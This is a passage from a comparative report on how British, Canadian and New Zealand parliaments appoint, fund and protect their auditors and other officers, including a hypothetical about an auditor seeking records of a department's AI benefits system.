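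The final cost is still unclear. In April 2026 the ministry reported that about 4,000 people had arrived under the route, and promised a new estimate of the cost of the whole Afghan programme once it had confirmed its actual spending. That month it also explained a £2.5 billion correction to its 2024-25 accounts for legal claims connected with Afghanistan, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Defence* (2026).

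### The proposed protocol

The Public Accounts Committee reported on 14 November 2025 that the ministry had known the risks of handling the data as it did, and had learned too little from earlier mistakes. The unit had 49 data breaches between 2021 and 2025, seven of them serious enough to report to the Information Commissioner. The committee also concluded that, by keeping the programme secret, the ministry had failed in its responsibility to enable scrutiny by MPs and the NAO.

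It proposed that the ministry agree a protocol with the committee and the auditor, so that both would get "sufficient and timely information" if anything similar happened again. It also proposed that the Treasury tell accounting officers in every department how to act when there is a super-injunction.

The government accepted both recommendations in January 2026 and set a target of spring. The committee had asked for a protocol to which the auditor was a party, but the ministry said that Treasury guidance would cover the most extreme cases.

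The Treasury issued *Sharing information covered by injunctions* (2026) on 28 July. When a department considers seeking or renewing a super-injunction, its accounting officer must now tell ministers explicitly whether the order needs to let the department share information with the Comptroller and Auditor General. An accounting officer who thinks the auditor should not be told must put the case to ministers and record the reasons and how long the secrecy should last. The department should also think about asking the court to let it brief members and clerks of the Public Accounts Committee.

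This is an improvement, because someone now has to raise the question before the department goes to court, and a judge could write an exception for the auditor into the order. But the Treasury has not required departments to tell the auditor. It decided it could not prescribe a course of action because each case is different and the court sets the terms. It noted only that the auditor and the committee "expect" the auditor to hear of anything that could have material financial consequences. If ministers decide not to tell him, he will not know about the decision and so cannot object to it. The guidance also applies only to super-injunctions, so ministers who classify a programme instead of going to court do not have to follow these steps.

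### A committee for sensitive spending

On 25 March 2024, the Public Accounts Committee approved *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024), which warned that Parliament could not properly examine secret spending. On the same day, the cabinet committee extended the secret scheme to thousands more people. The Public Accounts Committee did not know about the scheme and the timing was a coincidence, but its report described the problem well.

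The report was about sensitive spending outside the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee, the statutory committee of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies. The two largest examples were the nuclear deterrent, on which the Ministry of Defence expected to spend £99.5 billion over ten years, and support for the special forces, at more than £1.1 billion. Parliament dealt with such spending through informal arrangements. Under one of them, agreed in 1982, the ministry was to report secret projects costing more than £250 million to the Public Accounts Committee. The estimate for the Afghan scheme was more than three times that amount.

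The committee was particularly worried about confidential briefings to one or two people. Someone briefed this way could not consult colleagues, write a report or follow the matter up, and would carry a heavy responsibility alone. The NAO's audit director was in much the same position and had even less information.

The committee recommended setting up a new select committee before the coming general election to examine value for money in these areas, with the NAO's help and taking evidence in private where necessary. The new committee would have let Davies report in confidence, which would have met part of Williams's objection about meaningful scrutiny, but ministers would still have had to tell the committee or Davies that the scheme existed.

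In October 2024, after the election, the new government replied in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2024) that it was considering the proposal and expected to respond in early 2025. At the time, it was itself running the Afghan scheme in secret. In November 2025 the Public Accounts Committee reported that the proposal was still under consideration "at the highest level within government", and complained that progress was far too slow.

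## Canada: many agents of Parliament, most of them funded through ministers

The cabinet appoints eight of Canada's nine federal agents of Parliament, with Parliament's approval. Six of the nine depend on ministers for their budgets, including ministers whose departments they investigate. The provinces and territories have their own agents. In 2018 the Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, counted 88 across the country.

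### Terms, votes and removal

The Library of Parliament lists the nine officers, their terms of office and the votes that approve them. Each officer's statute sets the rule for removal.

| Officer | Term | Approved by | Removal needs a vote of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General | 10 years | both houses | both houses |
| Chief Electoral Officer | 10 years, not renewable | House of Commons | both houses |
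| Commissioner of Official Languages | 7 years | both houses | both houses |
| Information Commissioner | 7 years | both houses | both houses |
| Privacy Commissioner | 7 years | both houses | both houses |
| Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner | 7 years | House of Commons | House of Commons |
| Commissioner of Lobbying | 7 years | both houses | both houses |
| Public Sector Integrity Commissioner | 7 years | both houses | both houses |
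| Parliamentary Budget Officer | 7 years, renewable up to 14 in total | both houses | both houses |

Removal also requires a cause, such as misconduct, whereas British law requires no cause to remove the Comptroller and Auditor General. These rules protect a sitting officer but are less help when the post is vacant, and Canadian governments have often been slow to fill vacancies.

### How the cabinet fills the posts

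The Privy Council Office and the Prime Minister's Office run the search for a new officer. The cabinet then consults the leaders of the recognised parties and nominates a candidate, and one or both houses vote on the nomination. In late 2017 the Public Policy Forum, a think tank, held 20 interviews and three roundtables with agents, officials and former politicians. Participants were almost unanimous that the federal appointment process was broken. According to participants, the consultation was in practice usually a phone call to the opposition on the eve of the appointment. The federal government and three provinces paid for the research, but the think tank kept editorial control.

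In 2011 Stephen Harper's Conservative government chose Michael Ferguson as Auditor General although he did not speak French, which its own search criteria required. The Liberals boycotted the vote, but he was appointed. Since 2013 the law has required every officer to speak both official languages on appointment. In 2017 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government tried to appoint Madeleine Meilleur, a former Liberal minister in Ontario, as Commissioner of Official Languages, but failed.

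Delay was an even more common complaint. Marc Mayrand, the Chief Electoral Officer, announced in June 2016 that he would leave at the end of that year, to give the government time to replace him before the 2019 election. His permanent successor started in June 2018. One candidate selected for a senior post heard nothing for six months and had taken a different job by the time the government confirmed the offer.

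The Public Policy Forum recommended that the prime minister's officials withdraw from the process and that legislators choose the officers. Alberta already worked this way. In 2017 a committee of six government and three opposition members hired a recruitment firm, interviewed candidates in private and unanimously recommended a new auditor general after six meetings. In Manitoba, by contrast, the two main parties took two and a half years to agree on a head for the province's elections office. Giving the opposition a real say can therefore lengthen a vacancy, but federal posts also stayed vacant for long periods when the opposition had no such say. Federal law has no equivalent of the British rule that an opposition MP must agree to the nominee for auditor before the vote.

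### Three routes to a budget

A federal officer's budget request takes one of three routes:

- **Through ministers.** The Information Commissioner sends a request for more money to the Minister of Justice, who passes it to the Minister of Finance. The finance minister or the prime minister then decides. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls departments' spending, handles these officers' budgets much as it handles a department's.
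- **Through the Speakers.** The Parliamentary Budget Officer's budget goes to the Speakers of both houses, and the Ethics Commissioner's to the Speaker of the House of Commons. The Speakers forward the figures to the Treasury Board, which puts them in the government's spending plans but does not review or approve them.
- **By statute.** Parliament votes money each year for the salaries of the Chief Electoral Officer's permanent staff. The officer can draw everything else directly from the government's central fund, because an election may come at any time and could not wait for ministers to approve the cost.

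The Auditor General takes the ministerial route, as do the commissioners for information, privacy, official languages, lobbying and public sector integrity.

Caroline Maynard, the Information Commissioner, objects to being funded through ministers. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, she told MPs that her office investigates complaints against the same departments that grant or reject her requests for money. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder on independent funding mechanism* calls this a real or apparent conflict of interest that could damage her credibility. The arrangement could do harm even if ministers never retaliated. A commissioner waiting for the finance minister to decide on a funding request has a reason to think twice about how she words a finding against the finance department, and complainants could reasonably wonder whether the request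 influenced her.

Governments can defend funding officers through ministers. Paul Thomas, a political scientist who has studied these offices across Canada, told the magazine Policy Options that Canadian democracy rests on ministers deciding how to spend public money, and that serving Parliament does not exempt an officer from this. The Treasury Board also has staff who know how to examine a budget, which most parliamentary committees lack. This is a good argument against letting officers set their own budgets, but a weaker one against sending their budgets through the Speakers, which two officers already do without obvious extravagance. Speakers traditionally get what they ask for because ministers do not want a constitutional quarrel over Parliament's own money.

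### The advisory panel of 2005 to 2011

Canada tried a compromise in 2005. After the officers and three parliamentary committees complained about the Treasury Board's control of the officers' budgets, the House of Commons set up an advisory panel of 13 MPs from all parties, chaired by the Speaker. The panel heard each officer's case for funding and recommended an amount to the Treasury Board, which still made the decision. Both the board and the officers had to justify their positions to MPs.

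The Treasury Board accepted the panel's figure every time but one, according to the Public Policy Forum. William Corbett, a former Clerk of the House, evaluated the panel in 2008 and concluded that it had reduced the appearance of a conflict of interest without weakening the government's control of public money. He recommended making it permanent.

Harper's Conservatives had governed without a majority since 2006. After they won one in 2011, the government stopped asking for the panel's advice. One former agent said that once the Conservatives had their majority, the idea of a committee acting independently of the governing party "went out the door". Another thought that MPs had lost interest because they lacked the staff to do the work well and gained nothing politically from it. Both may be right, but MPs' loss of interest does not explain the timing. The panel was also easy to end because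 it was a pilot project, without the statutory powers of Britain's Public Accounts Commission, and it lapsed when ministers stopped consulting it.

### Arguments over money since 2011

The Auditor General's office had the most public struggle over funding. When the Harper government cut departments' budgets, the office volunteered to cut its own by 8 per cent. Governments then gave it more to audit. Michael Ferguson, then Auditor General, asked for a permanent increase of $21.5 million and received only part of it, as Policy Options reported. The office went from 27 performance audits a year before the pandemic to 14.

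After Ferguson died in 2019, his deputy, Andrew Hayes, told the public accounts committee that parliamentary committees settle the auditor's budget in Britain and New Zealand (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #144 for Public Accounts*). Ferguson himself had suggested tying it to total government spending, so that the auditor's money would grow with the work. That formula would suit an auditor better than it would suit Maynard, whose workload depends on how many people complain. The committee recommended a fixed statutory funding mechanism, but the government did not adopt one. It eventually gave Ferguson's successor, Karen Hogan, $25 million more, which she used to hire 150 people. She then started campaigning for a new funding system, arguing that an auditor who gets money from an organisation she audits is open to pressure from it.

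Trudeau had promised to fix this in 2015, when he told a minister to ensure that agents of Parliament were properly funded and accountable only to Parliament. In June 2023 the Commons ethics committee was still recommending an independent funding mechanism for the officers who lacked one. Governments seem to find it easier to cover each shortage when it becomes embarrassing than to give up control of the officers' budgets.

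The Speakers' route does not remove all the pressure either. In 2025 the government of Prime Minister Mark Carney, Trudeau's successor, began a review to find savings across departments. The Parliamentary Budget Officer was exempt, but Jason Jacques, the interim officer, volunteered a 5 per cent cut from 2026-27 and reduced his own salary by $50,000, according to The Hill Times' *‘It’s not right’*. A few months later the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, found that growing demand for the office's work was straining its resources. A watchdog that reports on government waste may well feel that it should contribute to the savings. The Auditor General's office also volunteered a cut under Harper, and spent years trying to get the money back.

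### Kevin Page and the weak first version of the budget officer

Parliament created the Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006, after years in which the government had underestimated its surpluses and large programmes had gone over budget. The law gave the new officer very little protection. Under the 2006 text of the *Parliament of Canada Act*, the officer, then a Library of Parliament official, served "during pleasure", so the cabinet could dismiss him at any time without giving a reason. The cabinet also set his pay, and his budget was part of the Library's.

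Kevin Page, the first person in the post, soon came into conflict with Harper's government. He published estimates of the cost of the war in Afghanistan and of new F-35 fighter jets that were well above the government's own. The OECD describes disputes in these years over information, money and staff, as well as disputes with the Library itself. The Public Policy Forum describes an unnamed agent whose budget the government cut by 30 per cent soon after his office opened, and who got the money restored by going public. The description fits Page, who was one of the people the Forum consulted.

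Page also went to the Federal Court over his right to departments' figures. The court observed that Parliament had wanted every MP to have independent financial analysis because "the government of the day may be a majority government with strong party discipline". When the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer later quoted this passage, it also admitted that its formal protections were "quite modest". Page worked knowing that the cabinet could dismiss him, though it never did and he served out his five-year term.

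Page and his successor, Jean-Denis Fréchette, lobbied for a stronger office, and in 2017 Trudeau's government changed the law. According to the OECD's comparison of the two versions, the budget officer is now a separate officer of Parliament who hires staff and manages the office without the Library. The office's budget has its own line in the government's spending plans. The officer also has a clearer right to information, although tax records on individuals and companies remain hard to get. Under the current *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985), the cabinet can remove the officer only for cause and only if both houses ask it to.

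The 2017 reform left two gaps. If the post is empty, the cabinet can appoint anyone for up to six months without consulting the other parties or holding a vote. The law also gives the power to publish reports, accept requests and demand information to the officer personally, so the office's staff of about 40 can't do any of these things without an officer.

### Seven weeks without a budget officer

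Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended on 2 September 2025. Two parliamentary committees had urged the government to reappoint him, but he learned in a phone call on his last day that it would not, according to Jacques's testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates (*Evidence*, 2026). Jacques, then a senior official in the office, had found out only three days before the deadline that he was on the shortlist for the interim job.

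The Prime Minister's Office said that Giroux's term had expired while Parliament was away, so the government could not have got a permanent successor approved in time. The government had known for seven years when the term would end. In 2024 Giroux had admitted and corrected a mistake in his office's work on the carbon tax. Jacques suspected that Giroux had lost his job for admitting it, and said so to The Hill Times, but in the same interview he conceded that he did not know why the government had not wanted Giroux back.

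Jacques soon showed that an interim officer could be blunt by calling the state of federal finances "stupefying", though he later qualified his remarks. The Conservatives wanted him to have the job permanently and said the Liberals were keeping him on a short leash. But because of the way he had been chosen, MPs and their staff also asked whether he belonged to the Liberal Party or had donated to it, and how well he knew Carney. An interim officer who wants the permanent job, as Jacques did, is open to suspicion whether or not he criticises the government.

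In November the same committee passed a motion asking to interview the candidates. The Prime Minister's Office replied that it did not feel bound by the motion. Jacques's six-month term ended on 2 March 2026 with no successor in place. The next day the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer announced in its *Operational Update During Parliamentary Budget Officer Vacancy* (2026) that it would publish no new reports and take no new requests. The government had presented its annual spending estimates to Parliament the week before. The office's analysts could continue work they had already started but could not legally publish a report on the estimates.

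A vacancy in the British Comptroller's post holds up the government's payments, but a vacancy in the budget officer's post inconveniences only the people who want independent figures. A government that disliked those figures could therefore gain from delaying an appointment. There is no evidence that Carney's government delayed for this reason. Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, had attributed the rushed appointment in September to the new government's inexperience in running the Prime Minister's Office. She said the same thing would be unacceptable a year later, but the government let the post fall vacant after six months. Lewis (2026), in *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal*, welcomed the eventual nomination but asked why it had taken so long to fill a predictable vacancy.

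The government nominated Annette Ryan, a deputy director of Canada's financial intelligence agency, on 9 March. The day after the announcement, the operations committee passed a motion recommending Jacques, which the committee's Conservative chair acknowledged was not binding, Western Standard reported. Ryan told MPs that she had known Carney when both were students at Oxford in the 1990s and that this would not influence her work. The House of Commons approved her on 21 April by 164 votes to 153, according to Morrison (2026), in *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO*. The Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois voted against her, while the New Democrats and Greens supported her. She started work the next day, after a gap of about seven weeks.

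So the government got its candidate over the objections of the largest opposition party, an outcome the British procedure is meant to prevent. Ryan had said she would leave "stark language" to politicians, but her first months do not suggest that she defers to the government. In September her office criticised the way the government defined types of spending in its new budget framework, as BNN Bloomberg's *Definitions in Ottawa's budget framework are inconsistent* (2026) reported. In November it questioned Carney's promise to spend less and invest more, and calculated that federal spending was up by $331.6 billion under his government, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026).

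The proposals for preventing another gap would each solve a different part of the problem:

- The OECD wants the law to set a timetable for appointments and to require cross-party support for an interim officer. Scherie Nicol, who led its review, pointed to Portugal, which requires a new budget officer 60 days before the old one's term ends.
- May would extend the outgoing officer's term automatically for six months.
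- Jacques would give the legal powers to the office instead of the officer, so that staff could keep publishing.

A deadline alone may not be enough, because a government can miss it. Jacques's proposal would do more to remove the advantage of delay, since the reports would continue even if the cabinet had not chosen anyone.

The OECD also favours ending reappointment, which Britain already rules out for its auditor. A former agent told the Public Policy Forum that a colleague had wondered whether to "go easy" on the government in the hope of a second term. In the Senate of Canada's *Parliamentary Budget Officer* (2026), Ryan promised senators that she would serve only one term, but the Act does not hold her successors to the same limit.

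### Officers who abused their independence

The rules that protect agents of Parliament from ministers also protect agents who behave badly. George Radwanski, the Privacy Commissioner, resigned in 2003 after a Commons committee reported on his lavish spending. The committee later found that he had falsified expense statements to mislead it, and he became the first person in 90 years to be found in contempt of Parliament. Christiane Ouimet, the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, resigned in 2010. The Auditor General investigated her office and reported serious concerns about her conduct. She had bullied her staff and failed to investigate wrongdoing properly, although her job was to protect public servants who reported such behaviour.

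Radwanski and Ouimet both resigned, as Sir John Bourn did in Britain, so Parliament did not need to vote either of them out. A parliamentary committee exposed Radwanski and another officer of Parliament exposed Ouimet, both without help from ministers, but the system was less good at detecting problems early. Public servants who had been through the normal performance reviews asked the Public Policy Forum who audits the auditors, and complained that agents escaped those reviews.

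In 2011 the seven agents then in office wrote to MPs with their own answer. They called the existing system "sound", noting that the Auditor General audited their accounts each year and the Public Service Commission checked their hiring. But they also asked for more scrutiny, including regular committee questioning about how they ran their offices, a more rigorous appointment process, and a permanent advisory panel. They suggested that the Auditor General could review their performance too. MPs mostly ignored these proposals.

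Part of the problem is that many agents have no committee that follows their work. The Auditor General has the public accounts committee, but some other officers' reports go to Parliament and nobody holds a hearing on them. One former agent asked, "What is the value of the work if Parliament never deals with it?" The Public Policy Forum recommended that every agent have a home committee, and that a legislature unwilling to provide one should consider whether the office deserved its status. It also recommended fewer, larger offices, since the Commissioner of Lobbying had only 28 staff. A former official complained that there was no way to get rid of an agent once Parliament had created one, but Ontario's government did so later that year.

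Its other remedy was a review by outside experts at least every five years. Some agents feared that performance reviews would threaten their independence, and they could if ministers or their MPs did the reviewing. Reviewers from similar offices elsewhere have less to gain from a bad verdict. Jacques commissioned such a review from the OECD on his first day as interim budget officer, and the team included current or former heads of budget offices in Ontario and the Australian state of Victoria. The team praised the office's work, recommended a more formal system for checking its reports, and criticised the government's delays in appointing the office's head. Ryan has said she would support regular reviews of this kind.

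## Canada: what happens when an auditor is refused documents

Canada's Auditor General has a broad legal right to government information, but in 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada decided that judges would not enforce that right against ministers who refused access. In 2023 an Ontario court made it harder for auditors to get records of confidential dealings with lawyers. The federal government promised in November 2026 to amend the law. The changes it has described would address the Ontario ruling but not the 1989 decision.

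### What the Act provides

Section 13 of the *Auditor General Act* gives the auditor "free access at all convenient times" to information relating to the job. Federal public servants must also supply whatever information and explanations the auditor considers necessary, even if their department disagrees. Another Act can restrict these rights only if it "expressly refers" to the subsection that grants them, so a general secrecy clause is not enough.

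Under section 7 of the Act, the auditor reports to the House of Commons every year and must state whether the office received all the information and explanations it required. The auditor can also send the House up to three additional reports a year, after giving the Speaker 30 days' notice. The Act does not settle whether the auditor can also take a refusal to court.

### The Petrofina papers

In February 1981 Petro-Canada, the state oil company, agreed to buy another oil company, Petrofina Canada. In March Parliament authorised up to $1.7 billion for the purchase, and in April a Petro-Canada subsidiary offered the shareholders $120 a share. Kenneth Dye, the Auditor General, wanted to know whether the price was reasonable. The Auditor General Act required him to report cases in which the government had spent money "without due regard to economy or efficiency", and he could not judge the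 price without seeing how the buyers had valued the shares.

Petro-Canada would not give Dye its valuation, and ministers would not give him the cabinet papers. He was not the company's own auditor, so he had weaker rights there than in a department. The Act let him ask the cabinet to order the company to cooperate, but the cabinet declined.

Dye sued, and the trial judge held that he was entitled to both the cabinet papers and the company's records. By then, Brian Mulroney's Conservatives had replaced the Liberal government that approved the purchase. The new government had little reason to protect a Liberal deal, but by convention Canadian governments keep their predecessors' cabinet papers secret and expect their successors to do the same. Ministers appealed, and in *Canada (Auditor General) v. Canada (Minister of Energy, Mines and Resources)* (1987), the Federal Court of Appeal ruled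 for them by a majority.

Dye then took the case to the Supreme Court as *Auditor General of Canada v. Minister of Energy Mines and Resources*. The court ruled unanimously against him in 1989. Chief Justice Brian Dickson, who wrote the judgment, started from section 7, in which Parliament had told its auditor to report a refusal to the House of Commons. Dickson thought this was an adequate remedy, and the one Parliament had chosen. Because the auditor worked on Parliament's behalf, a dispute about what he could see was a dispute between Parliament and the executive. If MPs thought ministers were hiding too much, they could insist on seeing the papers or change the law. The Act left it to the cabinet to decide whether to order the release of Petro-Canada's own records, and the cabinet answered to the House for that decision.

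Because the Court found that Dye had no remedy in the courts, it did not have to decide whether the secrecy of cabinet papers would have defeated his claim anyway.

The main criticism of the decision is that Dye's remedy depended on the people who had refused him. The Liberals had a majority when they bought Petrofina, and the Conservatives had one when they fought the case, so the auditor would have been complaining about ministers to a House in which most members supported them. The trial judge had recognised this problem. Dickson accepted that a government might control the House's response in practice, but held that judges could not take this into account, because a court must treat the majority's decision as the decision of the House.

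Dickson's position is defensible as constitutional law. A judge who ordered ministers to give cabinet papers to Parliament's own official would be intervening in a dispute that MPs had chosen not to pursue. But the Act's word "entitled" is rather misleading, because only a political majority can enforce the auditor's right, which makes the auditor weakest when the government has a secure majority.

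Reporting a refusal still has some effect, because the opposition and the press will use it. Even a minister who expects to win may prefer to avoid a public dispute with the auditor. Open refusals seem to have been rare for a long time after the Petrofina dispute. Sheila Fraser, a later Auditor General, told MPs in December 2006 that she recalled one instance, the Petro-Canada case of the early 1980s, according to openparliament.ca.

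### Laurentian University and its lawyers

The next important case was in Ontario. Laurentian University, in Sudbury, ran out of money in February 2021 and entered creditor protection, a court process that shields an insolvent organisation while it negotiates with the people it owes. The university received provincial grants, so Bonnie Lysyk, then Ontario's auditor general, began a value-for-money audit. She asked for records that included privileged documents, and the university refused to provide them.

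The case involved three kinds of legal privilege. Solicitor-client privilege protects confidential communications in which someone seeks or receives legal advice. Litigation privilege protects documents created mainly to prepare for a lawsuit, and settlement privilege protects negotiations to end one. Courts guard these privileges closely because clients might not tell their lawyers the truth if they feared that outsiders would read the lawyers' files.

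*Ontario AG appeal of Laurentian decision goes before courts* reported that Lysyk relied on section 10 of Ontario's Auditor General Act, which imposes a "duty to furnish information". The section also provides that giving the auditor a privileged document does not waive the privilege, and she argued that this protection made sense only if she could demand such documents. The university replied that the protection made equal sense if organisations handed them over voluntarily.

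Chief Justice Geoffrey Morawetz of the Superior Court ruled for the university, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld his decision on 1 May 2023. *Privilege is Sacrosanct* (Bower, Gill and colleagues, 2023) says that legislation must show a "clear, explicit and unequivocal intention" to override privilege, and that neither inference nor broad wording is enough. The appeal court applied this rule rather than asking which reading of section 10 was more natural. An Act that gives an auditor access to "all records" would therefore not cover privileged ones, although most people would read it as covering them.

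The law firm Langlois (2023) traces this rule to two Supreme Court precedents. One of them, the Blood Tribe case, stopped another federal agent of Parliament, the Privacy Commissioner, from demanding documents covered by solicitor-client privilege.

Legislators can override solicitor-client privilege whenever they like, provided they say so plainly. Requiring plain wording is reasonable when it protects a citizen from the state, but it suits an audit less well. A public body in serious trouble tends to discuss the problem with its lawyers, so an auditor investigating why a university became insolvent has a particular interest in the privileged files. A bill to change the wording of Ontario's Auditor General Act was already before the legislature when the court ruled, according to Law Times' *Auditor General Act does not permit Auditor General to override solicitor-client privilege*.

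### The federal promise of November 2026

The Ontario court was interpreting an Ontario statute, and its ruling does not bind federal courts. But section 13 of the federal Act does not mention privilege either, so federal bodies could make the same argument. The office of the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, has said that the Auditor General reported a "growing problem" in getting information for audits, and that the problem had worsened since the 2023 ruling. Hogan, the current Auditor General, told MPs that she needed the Act amended to clarify her right of access, and that her office had raised the matter repeatedly over several years.

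The Department of Finance Canada published *Budget 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Canadian Press reported the next day, in *Federal budget looks to restore auditor general’s access to privileged information* (2026), that the budget's list of planned legislative changes included one "to clarify and modernize" the auditor's access to information. Officials briefing journalists could not explain exactly what this meant, but knew the Auditor General's office had asked for it. Champagne's office then confirmed that the changes would restore access to privileged documents by addressing privilege explicitly. They would also cover how auditors protect the information they receive and allow the Auditor General to appoint an external auditor.

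Hogan's office declined to elaborate, citing a "budget blackout period" in which federal bodies send questions about the budget to the Department of Finance. Parliament's auditor therefore left a minister's department to explain her powers.

The government's talk of restoring access suggests that many federal bodies used to hand over privileged documents even though the law did not clearly require it. If so, the Ontario ruling showed reluctant departments and their lawyers that they had a respectable argument for refusing, but it did not take away a federal right of access.

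The House of Commons approved the budget on 19 November, as The Canadian Press reported in *Liberals’ 2026 budget passes in House of Commons* (2026). That vote endorsed the government's plans, but amending the Auditor General Act requires a bill. The government has introduced Bill C-43, the *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, to carry out parts of the budget. Its first two parts concern taxes. The first 27 divisions of the third part change laws on subjects from stablecoins to endangered species, but none is devoted to the Auditor General Act, so it is unclear whether the promised amendment will come in this bill or a later one.

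After Laurentian, a clause that only "clarified" access to all relevant information would probably fail to cover privileged documents. Parliament would need to name solicitor-client, litigation and settlement privilege, and to provide that showing a document to the auditor does not waive the privilege. Without the provision on waiver, a department that cooperated with an audit might have to give its legal advice to someone suing it.

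### Asking for the records of an AI system

Suppose a federal department buys an AI model from a company to help decide benefit claims, and the system wrongly cuts off some claimants. The auditor asks for the contract, the results of the department's tests, the system's logs and the findings of an internal investigation into the mistakes. The department objects that some of this is commercially confidential and some is privileged.

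Commercial confidentiality is a weaker objection than legal privilege, because the Laurentian rule protects privilege but not business secrets in general. A confidentiality clause in a contract cannot override section 13 because it is not an Act of Parliament, so the department should hand over the contract and its test results. The auditor might still be unable to publish them, since a government may suppress part of an audit report on commercial grounds, as Australia's did.

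Records that only the supplier holds are harder to get. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the department may never have had the full logs, let alone the training records. Public servants have a duty to answer the auditor's questions, but the supplier's engineers are not public servants. Section 13 does not specify who must provide the auditor's "free access", and a supplier could plausibly argue that it applies only to information the government holds. The department could avoid this argument with a contract that requires the supplier to cooperate with auditors, but the requirement would have to be in place before anything went wrong.

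A government might instead run an AI project through a Crown corporation, a state-owned company. The *Financial Administration Act* lets the corporation's auditor demand information from its present and former directors, officers and employees. This could be very useful, because an engineer who had resigned over a safety problem would have to answer. But only the corporation's auditor or examiner has this right, so an AI commissioner would need a similar power in a separate law.

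Privilege would be the most serious obstacle to getting the internal investigation. Litigation privilege might cover it if lawyers commissioned it mainly because claimants were suing. The logs would not become privileged just because someone had sent them to a lawyer, so the auditor could have millions of log entries but not the document that explained them. An organisation might also have its lawyers commission all its safety tests, and an auditor who could not read the results would struggle to show that the claim of privilege was improper.

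When the government is the lawyers' client, the privilege belongs to the government, and ministers can waive it. They could therefore give the auditor a department's legal advice without any amendment by Parliament. They cannot waive a supplier's privilege, so the auditor would need either the supplier's consent or explicit words in a statute to see the supplier's own legal files.

Even with those words, a minister could still refuse. Lysyk lost because Ontario's Act limited what she could see, but Dye lost because the Supreme Court would not order ministers to show him anything, whatever the Act allowed. An amendment about privilege would leave that 1989 decision in place, so the auditor would still have to report the refusal to the House and rely on MPs to act. By the time they did, the department might have replaced the model and deleted the logs. Parliament could let the auditor ask the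 Federal Court to order disclosure, but Champagne's office did not mention any such power when it described the planned changes.

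## New Zealand: officers chosen by an all-party committee

In New Zealand, a committee open to every party in Parliament chooses the officers of Parliament and recommends their budgets. It tries to agree on each appointment unanimously, so a government cannot normally use its majority to impose a candidate. The country has kept the number of offices to three: the Controller and Auditor-General, the Ombudsmen and the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment.

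### The three offices

The Auditor-General audits public bodies of every size, from government departments to cemetery trusts. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *The Auditor-General's relationship with Parliament*, an Auditor-General can serve only one seven-year term. The deputy is also an officer of Parliament and can use all the Auditor-General's powers, so the office can keep working while the top post is vacant. Canada's budget office had no such deputy when it stopped publishing new reports in March 2026.

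The Ombudsmen investigate complaints about central and local government, including refusals to release official information, and inspect prisons and other places of detention. The law allows for several Ombudsmen, but the Chief Ombudsman is now the only permanent one. The New Zealand Government's *Vote Ombudsmen* (2026) estimated that the office would complete about 7,800 complaints about administration and 3,500 about official information in the year to June 2026.

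The Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment has a much smaller office. Simon Upton, commissioner since 2017, described it in *WAI 3325 Climate Change Priority Inquiry* (June 2026) to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown. He reported a budget of just under NZ$5 million and the equivalent of 16 full-time analysts to cover the whole system of environmental management. They produce three to five long investigations a year. In the latest full year they also wrote nearly 40 responses to proposed laws and policies, up from fewer than ten in 2020/21, because the government was making so many changes. The commissioner chooses what to investigate, can demand information, and for one kind of inquiry has the same powers as a commission of inquiry.

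The Governor-General, who represents the Crown, can remove any of these officers only if the House of Representatives asks. New Zealand has no second chamber, so a vote in that House is enough, whereas removing the British auditor takes a vote in both Houses.

### The criteria of 1989

Parliament created its first officers without much of a plan. It established the Ombudsman in 1962, followed by a privacy commissioner for the Wanganui Computer Centre in 1976 and the environment commissioner in 1987. The Wanganui centre ran a database that the police and other law enforcement agencies shared, so its commissioner was an officer of parliament who oversaw a single government computer system. Parliament abolished that post in 1993.

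In 1989 the Finance and Expenditure Committee looked into what the status was for. Its report set five criteria:

- An officer must exist only to check the arbitrary use of power by the executive.
- An officer must do only work that the House could do itself if it wished.
- Parliament should create officers only rarely.
- The House should review from time to time whether each office still deserves the status.
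- Each officer should have a separate Act devoted mainly to that position.

The government of the day endorsed the committee's recommendations. The Auditor-General holds the oldest of these posts but formally became an officer of Parliament only in 2001.

The second criterion excludes the most candidates. MPs could examine the government's accounts themselves, if they had the time and training, so an auditor does parliamentary work. But MPs would not normally investigate whether two companies had fixed their prices. Ferguson says people had called for the Commerce Commission, which enforces competition law, to become an office of Parliament, along with the Children's Commissioner, the human rights commissioner and the police complaints authority, but Parliament made none of them officers.

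Many of these watchdogs instead became Crown entities, public bodies that are legally separate from government departments but still part of the executive. The *Crown Entities Act 2004* created a category of "independent Crown entity" for those that needed protection from ministers' directions and arbitrary dismissal. Robert Buchanan, a lawyer whose research Ferguson draws on, argued that this largely settled the matter, since the law can protect a body's independence within the executive and a body should not become an office of Parliament for that reason alone.

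Buchanan's argument is weakest on funding. Ministers control the departmental budgets that fund independent Crown entities, so a government could weaken one by restricting its funding, without dismissing anybody. Ministers also take the lead on appointments. In July 2026 the social development minister, Louise Upston, announced that Jane Searle would be the next Children's Commissioner for five years (LiveNews.co.nz, *Children’s Commissioner appointed*, 2026). Searle had been a police detective, a lawyer and head of a child protection charity, and nothing suggests she was a partisan choice. But the House did not vote on her appointment, and a children's commissioner often has to criticise the ministers responsible for children in state care.

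Under these criteria, an officer who checked the government's own use of AI could qualify, but a regulator of private AI companies probably could not, even if it needed to be independent of ministers.

### How the committee chooses an officer

The Officers of Parliament Committee came out of the same 1989 inquiry. Beattie (2006), a senior parliamentary clerk, described how it worked in his paper *Officers of Parliament*. The Speaker chairs it, and every party in the House may have a seat, though larger parties get more. In the Parliament elected in 2002, six of the eight parties took seats and the two smallest chose not to. A party without a seat can ask to take part in a particular item but cannot vote.

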